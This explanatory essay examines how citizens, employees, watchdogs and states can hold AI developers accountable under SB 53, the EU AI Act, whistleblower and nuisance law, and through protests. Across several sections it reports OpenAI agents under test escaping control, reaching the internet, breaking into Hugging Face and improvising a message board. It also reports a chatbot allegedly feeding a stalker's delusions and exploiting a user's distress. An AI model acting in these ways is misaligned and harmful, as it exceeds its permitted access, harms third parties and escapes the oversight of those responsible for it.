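Some people consider SB 53's narrowness a strength. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for concentrating on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. They have a point, because models often misbehave in tests, and a small office that received 10,000 reports a month might overlook a serious one.

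But a narrow rule can still cover incidents in which nobody is hurt. Legislators could require reports only when a model gets into somebody else's system, which would have covered all seven rows of the table and probably few false alarms. There is a precedent in aviation, where NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976, because the same mistake may kill people the next time.

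OpenAI now supports a change of this kind, though Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that the company had opposed the law. In a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company asks the state to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security "and compromise the third party's confidential information". The conduct would have to meet both conditions, so the probing of Hugging Face in May might not count. The wording would require developers to watch for incidents but doesn't specify whom they must tell.

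Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends SB 53's basic bargain, in which the state trusts developers to manage risks and gives officials ways to verify what they claim. It concludes that California still has to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Until then, ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) is probably right that enforcement will depend on press reports, tips from insiders and the attorney general's suspicions. (ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group.)

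### What an employee may disclose, and to whom

California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if they are "covered employees", meaning people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An OpenAI engineer who maintains training software might not have qualified if they had told the state's attorney general in late May that models under test had reached the internet. Contractors don't qualify because legislators removed them from the bill.

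A safety researcher would qualify but would also need reasonable cause to believe either that OpenAI's activities posed a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that OpenAI had broken SB 53. Either would have been hard to argue in May, when there was no known victim. An older California law protects all employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government, but it doesn't help much when the dangerous conduct may be legal.

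An employee who qualifies gets fairly strong protection. The developer can't use a contract to stop them from going to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over the problem. If the developer retaliates, the employee can sue and has to show only that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and the developer may have to pay the employee's legal fees if it loses.

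Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made each report, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter, excluding any director or officer accused of wrongdoing. From 2027, the attorney general will publish anonymised totals of whistleblower reports.

SB 53's list of people an employee may tell does not include journalists, outside evaluators or victims such as Hugging Face. The insiders who described the attack to Reuters spoke anonymously, and the law would have given them little protection if OpenAI had identified them. New York's final law contains no whistleblower protection, according to Morrison Foerster.

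The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects more people, including employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff, if they have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. Since 2 August 2026, it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. Whistleblowers may go directly to the authorities. They may also go to the press if they reported a breach and nobody took appropriate action in time, normally within three months, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. An employer that punishes them afterwards must prove it had another reason.

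The AI Office opened its own reporting tool in November 2025. People who work with a developer of general-purpose models can anonymously submit documents in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. An employee in San Francisco can use it too, but European protection against dismissal may not help them much in a Californian court. Their main protection would be anonymity, which is weak if only a few people knew the information.

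In Washington, Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who tell a regulator, Congress, the attorney general or a supervisor about any of the following:

- a breach of federal law connected with AI
- a security weakness that could let somebody steal the technology
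- a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security

The last item is the most useful, because an employee wouldn't have to identify a broken law. Under the bill, the engineer in the May example would have a reasonable claim to protection. Someone who lost their job could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court, where remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. No employment contract could waive these rights. The bill hadn't become law by early December and will expire with this Congress in January unless it passes first.

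Employees already have one federal route, which is to report a company to the Securities and Exchange Commission for making false statements to investors. The commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. For example, an employee could have reported Anthropic if it had lied in its prospectus about its training delay. Employees can't use this route to report a danger that the company has described honestly.

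### Confidentiality agreements and company shares

Employees of AI companies usually sign confidentiality agreements, and much of their pay is in shares that they receive over several years. An engineer who loses their job halfway through a $4 million grant may forfeit $2 million. Even shares that an employee already owns can be hard to sell while the company is private, because the company largely controls when they can be sold. A court might eventually compensate an employee who was fired for reporting a breach, but few people would risk their family's savings on that chance.

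Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI and resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as its systems became more capable. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and its documents allowed it to cancel the vested shares of anyone who refused. Those who signed were not allowed to mention the agreement. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned.

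Vox revealed the agreements in May 2024. Altman said within days that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause, but Vox then published company documents that contained it and had his signature. OpenAI released most former staff from the promise and said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, so Kokotajlo kept his. By this measure the disclosure worked well, but it depended on someone willing to lose a fortune and a journalist who obtained the documents. No law appears to have forced OpenAI to back down.

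Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's alignment team, wrote in a 2023 memo that the company's security was inadequate against theft by foreign governments. He later shared the memo with some board members. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. He says managers told him that the memo was a major reason. OpenAI says his security concerns didn't lead to his dismissal and accused him of leaking information. He had shared a document about safety planning with outside researchers for feedback and says he first removed anything sensitive.

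SB 53 might now protect a researcher who sent that memo to the board, if a court accepted that weak security posed a specific and substantial danger. It would not protect anyone who sent the planning document to outsiders, so an employer with mixed motives could still cite that disclosure as grounds for dismissal. A similar disagreement surrounds the employees OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 after they dealt with outside evaluators.

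### Outside trackers of company promises

Some possible breaches come to light without a leak, because the evidence is in documents that developers publish. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity. The watchdog argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI denied any violation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also act autonomously over long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Anyone could follow the argument by comparing the framework with OpenAI's report on the model.

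The Midas Project also records changes to developers' policies, including unannounced ones. The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies twice a year. According to KQED, the institute found in its summer 2026 index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if they approached certain red lines.

Because SB 53 makes large developers publish material changes to their frameworks, readers can find a removed promise by comparing versions. But this comparison doesn't show whether a developer ran its tests the way its framework describes. Four of the seven incidents in the table were OpenAI's, and its published framework would not have revealed any of them.

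## Complaints and lawsuits: what a citizen can file

Suppose a teacher in Lisbon compares OpenAI's safety framework with its report on a new model and concludes the company skipped a test it had promised to run. She has no inside information, and the model hasn't harmed her. She can complain to a Portuguese authority, which may have no power over the model. A teacher in Los Angeles in the same position could write to California's attorney general but couldn't sue OpenAI herself over the missing test.

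### Complaining in the EU

Since 2 August 2026, *Article 85* of the EU AI Act has let any person or organisation complain if they have grounds to think somebody has broken the act. The law firm Steptoe notes that they don't need a specific interest or legal standing, so they don't have to show that the suspected violation affected them. Legislators kept this right when they amended the act in July, according to the copy of the amended text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*.

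A citizen's complaint under Article 85 of the EU AI Act goes to a market surveillance authority, a national body that checks whether products on sale comply with EU rules. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work and handle it under its own procedures. Article 85 doesn't require it to investigate, reach a decision or reply by any date.

Steptoe describes the act's rights as limited compared with those under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Someone who complains under the GDPR can go to court if the authority ignores the complaint or gives no update within three months. But the campaign group noyb, which files many such complaints, calculated that only 1.3% of cases before data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine. That figure doesn't include cases where the company fixed the problem without being fined.

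The teacher also has to work out who enforces the rules on models. Article 85 covers breaches of any part of the act, which on its face includes the duties of general-purpose model developers. But Article 88 gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce those duties. The Portuguese authority may ask the Commission to act but doesn't have to.

A citizen might do better with a complaint about ChatGPT as a product than about the model behind it. When a company builds a product on its own model, Article 75 of the EU AI Act gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over that product. A skipped safety test, however, is a failing in how OpenAI handled the model. She can still write to the AI Office about it, but the act doesn't specify what the office must do with her letter. If the office ignores her, she can complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates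 poor administration by EU bodies but can't force the Commission to act.

Companies that build on a general-purpose model have a clearer right to complain. Article 89 lets these "downstream providers" file a complaint that the model's developer has broken the act. A Portuguese firm whose tutoring app runs on OpenAI's model would have to give a contact point for OpenAI, describe the facts and explain which provisions it thinks OpenAI broke. But the firm depends on OpenAI and may not want to annoy it. A campaign group could perhaps gain the same right by offering a free chatbot built on the model, because a provider under the act doesn't have to charge for its product.

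Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The experts don't need to allege a breach, so they could send an alert about a dangerous model even if its developer had followed every rule. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate. The teacher could send her evidence to a panel member, but she can't require the panel to issue an alert.

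The European Commission's *Recital 170* makes clear that the right to complain under Article 85 leaves other remedies in place, and one of them could be stronger. The EU's directive on representative actions lets approved consumer organisations sue companies for breaching listed laws, which now include the AI Act. An organisation that only wants the court to stop a practice doesn't have to prove that any consumer lost money. It would have to persuade the court that the breach might harm consumers' collective interests, and no court appears to have decided whether a developer's failure to test its model meets that standard.

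### Reporting in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the Office of Emergency Services to give the public a way to report critical safety incidents. A report has to include the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model, which an outsider will often have to guess.

The California Office of Emergency Services "shall review" reports from developers but only "may review" those from the public. Both kinds of report are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist can't use that law to find out what people have reported. The office's yearly reports will cover only incidents it has reviewed, according to its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A report from the public that the office never reviewed might therefore be missing even from the totals.

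A skipped test isn't a critical safety incident, so the Los Angeles teacher would have to write to the attorney general instead. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, according to Public.Law's copy of the penalty clause. A statute can give private people the right to sue over a breach of it, which is called a private right of action. SB 53 gives that right only to whistleblowers who suffer retaliation.

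California's unfair competition law may offer another option. It lets people who have lost money or property sue over unlawful business practices, sometimes even when the law that the business broke gives them no right to sue. A company that paid for a model because of a false safety claim might try this, but the teacher couldn't, because she has lost no money or property.

### The Midas Project against OpenAI

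In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog, claimed that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities. The watchdog read OpenAI's framework as requiring these safeguards for any model rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that they were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods.

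OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and told Nolan that it had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report published with the model. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* found that OpenAI refers to "activating associated safeguards" in the report's introduction but concedes on page 29 that the measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

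Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the framework didn't look ambiguous to him. If it is, a court would have to decide which side the ambiguity should favor. Judges often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI. But when an unclear rule carries a penalty, they tend to interpret it in the defendant's favor.

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company still needs to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It relied on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a reasonable ground for doubt, but success on separate tasks doesn't prove that a model can pursue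 its own plan for weeks.

Tyler Johnston, the watchdog's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since developers choose their own safety plans.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law, including on AI, but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had the same kind of safeguard. Ten months after the original allegation, the attorney general doesn't appear to have announced a decision. The silence may be ordinary confidentiality, but the Midas Project can't tell whether anyone is looking into its claim, and it can't bring the case itself.

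### What a private lawsuit needs

To sue in an American federal court, a person needs standing. They must show that they have suffered a concrete injury or face an imminent one, that the defendant's conduct caused it, and that a court ruling could remedy it. To win, they must usually also show that the defendant owed them a legal duty and that breaching it caused the harm.

A stalking victim suing OpenAI under the name Doe has a case that fits these requirements fairly well. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports her allegation that the chatbot worsened a man's delusions and helped him plan violence. Police later arrested him, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. Doe says she sent OpenAI a notice of abuse, and that the company acknowledged it was "extremely serious and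 troubling" but took no further action against the account.

She has standing because she was injured herself. She can base the duty on ordinary law, which requires companies to design products with reasonable care and warn of their dangers. Causation is probably the hardest part, because OpenAI can argue that the man would have stalked her anyway. But she can ask for his conversations with ChatGPT and try to show how his behaviour changed.

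The Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) is closer to the teacher's worry. It alleges that Altman overruled his safety team and squeezed months of testing of the GPT-4o model into one week. It also alleges that the model collected intimate details about Michael's deteriorating mental state and used them to keep him hooked. A court can consider the rushed testing because the complaint connects it to one man's suffering. If GPT-4o had harmed nobody, private individuals would probably have had no case over the testing.

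Suppose skipping a test adds a 1-in-100,000 chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people, which is 100 deaths on average. Nobody can identify those 100 people in advance, and each person worldwide bears an extra risk of only about 1 in 80 million. A federal judge would probably call this a grievance that everybody shares and leave it to legislators. People can't easily get standing to sue by spending money on protection either. In 2013, the Supreme Court denied standing to lawyers and journalists who had taken costly precautions against surveillance, because the threat wasn't "certainly impending".

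Courts have occasionally accepted a small risk as grounds for a lawsuit when an expert could quantify it. In 2006, a federal appeals court let an environmental group challenge a rule on a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. An expert had estimated that two to four of the group's nearly 500,000 members would get skin cancer as a result. No comparable estimate exists for a skipped AI test, and any figure would depend heavily on the expert's assumptions.

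A lawsuit is easier to win after harm has occurred, but suing afterward is a poor way to deal with a catastrophe. A developer that caused $500 billion in damage probably couldn't pay for it, and compensation can't help people who have died.

### How a state can sue over a risk

A state attorney general can sue without having been personally injured. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The front page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

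Under the first law, the state alleges that OpenAI misled people by promising strict control and constant oversight of its experiments while deliberately leaving safeguards out of the models it was testing. The state also claims that the experiments are a public nuisance, which in California is a harm affecting a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) summarises the argument that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. This argument is close to the teacher's complaint, but California lets private parties sue over a public nuisance only if it injures them in some special way, which might be true of Hugging Face but not of the teacher.

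According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). IBTimes UK cautions that these weren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the claims, and OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. It also says it has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the state.

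The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total would be only $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents and the two named companies, but it could run to billions if the court counted every Californian customer whom OpenAI had misled. The state's request for a court order may matter more than the penalties. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

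Public nuisance is an uncertain basis for a lawsuit like this. California's courts accepted such a claim against companies that had promoted lead paint, but that case began in 2000 and settled for $305 million in 2019. Oklahoma's highest court rejected a similar claim over opioids in 2021. OpenAI can argue that a risk isn't yet a nuisance, and a 19-year case would outlast many generations of models. The claim about misleading statements is more conventional and may be easier to prove.

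Most other state lawsuits against OpenAI concern harm that people say they have already suffered. Florida filed the first in June 2026. It named Altman personally and treated ChatGPT as a defective product, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. By November, at least eight states had sued over the chatbot's alleged effects on children and vulnerable adults.

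Citizens can still help a state build its case. In August, a coalition of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the break-in, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says the company may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. The letter, on the Iowa Attorney General's letterhead (2026), cites news reports about the attack. California Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that his office has asked anyone with relevant information to send it in. A researcher who has found traces of OpenAI's agents on a website could contribute more by sending that evidence to his office than by filing their own lawsuit.

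### Petitions over OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a non-profit, which gave campaigners another reason to write to attorneys general, who supervise charities. Members of the public usually can't sue a charity for abandoning its mission. When OpenAI planned to restructure, the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* asked Bonta to stop it from enriching investors with more than $300 billion in charitable assets. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, to reject a plan to give the non-profit a $100 billion stake.

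MLex (2025) reported that the two attorneys general warned OpenAI's board in September 2025 that they would enforce the safe deployment of AI as part of its charitable mission. In October, they let the restructuring go ahead on conditions. The non-profit kept the power to appoint the company's board and received a stake worth about $130 billion. Campaigners got less than they wanted, and their influence is hard to judge because the attorneys general were already reviewing the plan.

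In May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 organisations asked Bonta to revisit the agreement, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The coalition pointed to evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and asked for an investigation into a contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported. Musk claimed that OpenAI had taken his donations and then abandoned its non-profit mission. His donations gave him a more personal claim than most critics have, but he lost because the jury decided that he had sued too late, without settling whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

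The agreement could still help campaigners, because it gives the two officials a continuing reason to examine OpenAI's safety decisions. In September 2026, the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) published an account of the choices OpenAI's staff made before the Hugging Face attack. According to the account, staff accidentally destroyed possible evidence when their rebuild of a crashed service wiped the agents' improvised message board.

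### Channels in other fields

Environmental and nuclear law offer three other models for public complaints.

| Channel | Who can use it | Is an answer guaranteed? | Can it produce a court order without officials' help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone | No | No |
| California's SB 53, incident report | Anyone | No | No |
| US Clean Water Act, citizen suit | Anyone whose interests the pollution affects | Yes, from a court | Yes |
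| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, petition | Anyone | Yes, with written reasons | No |
| Aarhus Convention, compliance committee | Members of the public, against a government | Yes, if the committee accepts the case | No |

The Clean Water Act lets citizens sue a polluter that exceeds its permit. They must first give the polluter and the authorities 60 days' notice, which allows the polluter to stop or the government to bring its own case. If the government is already pursuing the polluter diligently in court, they can't sue separately. A judge can order the polluter to comply and impose a penalty for each day of violation. The penalty goes to the US Treasury, but the polluter may have to pay the citizens' legal costs.

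These suits work well partly because polluters must measure their own discharges and publish the results. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 2000, a company had exceeded its mercury limit 489 times. The court found that residents had standing to sue because they had stopped using the river out of reasonable concern, even though they hadn't proved that the mercury damaged it. Most citizen suits settle, so court victories are a poor measure of their success.

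A citizen suit over AI would often have no numerical limit to enforce, like the one for mercury. A court could easily tell whether a developer had published a report, but it would struggle to decide whether the developer had kept a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards.

Under 10 CFR 2.206, anyone can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to modify, suspend or revoke a nuclear operator's licence. Its staff must either start a proceeding or explain in writing why they won't. Courts have generally refused to review these decisions, and the commission's inspector general reported in 2017 that none of the 38 petitions filed over four fiscal years had led to an order. Some petitions may still have prompted closer inspections, and some were presumably weak. Even so, a right to a written answer doesn't seem to achieve much when nobody else can overrule the regulator.

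The Aarhus Convention, an environmental treaty, lets members of the public complain about their governments to a committee of nine independent experts. In 2008, the legal charity ClientEarth complained that the EU made it too hard for environmental groups to challenge its decisions in court. The committee agreed, and the EU changed its law in 2021. Thirteen years is too long for a dispute over one AI model, but a similar committee could help if a regulator routinely ignored complaints about AI.

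### Whether the public should be able to sue

A private right of action would make enforcement depend less on one office. California's attorney general has limited staff to pursue AI companies and every other kind of offender. The state also has money at stake. The Los Angeles Times reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, but a later attorney general might be more reluctant.

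Opponents of private lawsuits fear that lawyers would bring weak cases to extract settlements. They can point to an Illinois law on fingerprints and face scans, which lets people sue for fixed damages. In 2023, the state's highest court ruled that each scan could be a separate violation. White Castle, a burger chain, estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 workers. Legislators limited the damages the next year. But private lawsuits under the same law won $650 million from Facebook for its users, so banning them entirely would have removed a strong deterrent.

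Rivals could misuse the right to sue too. Musk's company xAI competes with OpenAI, so he may have had commercial as well as charitable reasons for suing. A competitor that got a court to halt a training run for three months would gain a great deal even if it later lost the case. Lawsuits might also force developers to hand over details of their security, though judges can keep such documents confidential.

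The cost of defending baseless cases is a weaker objection to letting citizens sue the largest developers, which could pay $2 million in legal fees from less than an hour's revenue. The same bill could ruin a small company, so a private right of action should probably cover only large developers, as most of SB 53's duties already do.

How a citizen's right to sue is designed matters more than whether it exists. Legislators could copy the Clean Water Act by requiring 60 days' notice before a suit and sending any penalties to the state, so that people would have little reason to sue for profit. California's law on toxic chemical warnings has another useful filter, which requires a private person to consult an expert and certify that the case has merit before suing. The first AI suits could be limited to duties that a court can easily check, such as publishing a framework or running a specific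 test that the developer promised in it.

Such a law would have to send these cases to California's state courts, because those courts don't have to follow the federal rule that a plaintiff must have been personally harmed. The Los Angeles teacher could then notify OpenAI of the missing test. OpenAI would have 60 days to run it or show that she was wrong, and the attorney general could take over the case if it was strong.

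## Public pressure: letters, protests, employees and votes

The Los Angeles teacher can't sue OpenAI over a skipped test, but she can sign a letter, join a protest or vote. None of these obliges a developer to do anything. They work because a company that refuses may lose its reputation, staff or building permits, and a politician who refuses may lose a seat. A campaign therefore has a much better chance when the company or politician would give up little by agreeing.

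### Three open letters

The Future of Life Institute organised the first two letters in the table, and employees of AI companies signed the third. The signature counts date from early August 2026.

| Letter | Who could sign | Demand | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Anyone | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 31,810 |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Anyone | Ban the development of superintelligence until two conditions hold | 134,015 |
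| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Employees of frontier AI companies | US support for an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown | 1,324 |

The signature totals for the public letters are approximate. The institute filters out duplicates and checks names, and another copy of the pause letter's page shows a different total, 33,705.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a "public and verifiable" pause that included all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if developers didn't agree quickly. No developer announced a pause. OpenAI would have lost much of its lead if it had stopped for six months, whereas it got some bad press for ignoring the letter. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

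That April, Altman did say that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. But OpenAI had only just released GPT-4 and may never have planned to start its successor so soon, so his statement doesn't show that the letter changed the company's plans. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, credits the letter with sparking a global debate about a pause. That is plausible, although GPT-4, released eight days before the letter's date, would have started some of the same debate.

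The Statement on Superintelligence is a single sentence calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban should last until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Sanders and Casar introduced a bill with a similar aim eleven months later. The statement may have made such a bill easier to propose, but its influence is hard to isolate, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in the meantime and Sanders was already trying to stop new data centres in March.

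Pacing the Frontier got the warmest reception from the companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 employees, including senior executives, had signed by the day after its publication. The software developer and blogger Willison gives a later count of 1,324. In a statement that thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI endorsed the effort and said the world would need to slow AI "at some point in the future".

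The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter asked for neither a stop nor a pause. A company could therefore agree to it without changing anything that week. Governments would have to do most of the work. Signing may have felt riskier for individual employees. On the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories withheld their names, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

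OpenAI announced a training pause three weeks after the letter, and by mid-September Amodei and Altman were both using the letter's language about pacing the frontier. The letter probably helped, but OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack only a week before the letter came out. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. The attack may well have caused both the letter and the pauses.

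### Google's late safety report

In 2025, a British campaign asked Google for much less than a pause. Google had promised in Seoul to test its models rigorously and be open about how it did so, but that March it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. About three weeks later it published a six-page summary, which critics found thin. The omission was serious because this was the model that passed Google's early-warning threshold for cyberattacks.

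PauseAI, a campaign group that wants an international halt to frontier development, accused Google of breaking a promise. In June 2025, several dozen people held a mock trial of the company outside Google DeepMind's London office. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) describes it as the group's biggest protest at the time. Members also emailed their MPs. On 29 August, 60 parliamentarians from several parties published a letter to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. TIME was the first to report it. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 signatories, including Lord Browne, a former defence secretary.

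Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model. It also confirmed that the UK's AI Security Institute got access only after the release. The wording of the Seoul pledge helped Google, because companies had promised to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* acknowledges that the commitments were voluntary.

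Google gave the institute access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before release. *One year of PauseAI UK* attributes this at least partly to the letter. The timing fits, and early access requires little from Google beyond some staff time. But that summer Google had also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which generally requires outside evaluation of the most capable models. Google may have planned to give the institute access anyway. Without internal documents or a statement from someone who made the decision, outsiders can't tell how much the 63 signatures contributed.

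Demands that would cost companies more have been less successful. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike for about a month outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to demand that it stop developing more powerful AI, but the company continued.

### When protest changes policy

The effect of a protest is hard to measure because people protest most where opinion is already moving their way. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) addressed this problem in *Do Political Protests Matter?* by studying the rallies that the conservative Tea Party movement held across the United States on 15 April 2009. Rain kept people away in some places. Since the rain had nothing to do with local politics, the researchers could compare otherwise similar places with large and small rallies.

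Places that had good weather on the day of the Tea Party rallies later had stronger local movements and more Republican votes in the 2010 midterms. Each extra protester brought the Republicans well over one extra vote. Members of Congress from those places also voted more conservatively. The rallies seem to have worked largely by recruiting people who kept organising afterwards, which suggests that PauseAI's emails to MPs may have mattered more than the mock trial. But the Tea Party drew hundreds of thousands of people and had a major party to work through, and AI protests have had neither so far.

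In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Nonviolent protests raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote in nearby counties by 1.6 to 2.5%. Violent protests moved white voters towards the Republicans in 1968, by an estimated 1.5 to 7.9%. Violence by opponents of AI could also turn voters against them. Local arguments over data centres have already led to arrests and reported threats, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

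### What employees can do

Frontier developers depend on a few thousand people whom they can't easily replace, so employees can disrupt their work in ways that protesters can't. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. The board reinstated him within five days of his dismissal. Microsoft had offered to hire them all, which made the threat believable, and many employees were about to sell shares whose value depended on the company's survival. This is probably the industry's clearest example of successful employee pressure, and the employees were opposing a non-profit board whose job was to put the mission before profit.

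Employees have also won concessions on safety and ethics, but mostly minor ones. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire, though it was small for a company of Google's size. After the protest, Google also promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in early 2026, nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist too. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that both companies were said to be negotiating for the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

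In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies publicly urged Governor Newsom to sign California's SB 1047. He vetoed it that month. Employees can pressure a company by threatening to leave, but they had no such leverage over the governor, and several of their employers were lobbying him not to sign. Resignations like Kokotajlo's have mostly worked through the press, by making people curious about what an insider had seen.

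OpenAI's staff may have had more success with their own president, Greg Brockman. He had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political network that opposes strict AI regulation, and planned to give another $25 million. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that he backed out of the second donation amid "massive pushback" from employees. The network had also just received a lot of bad publicity for helping to defeat a candidate, so he may have had more than one reason.

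### Local vetoes on data centres

Residents have more direct power over data centres than over models, because a data centre needs land, electricity and usually local permission. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the side opposing development won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

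Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the ballot measures on data centres began as citizen initiatives. In Trenton, Ohio, Barry Blankenship started a residents' group after developers proposed two projects near his home. Voters there then approved a charter amendment to ban data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, with 80% in favour in the unofficial count (WVXU, *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*, 2026). But projects in Ohio that already have permits or are under construction will largely go ahead.

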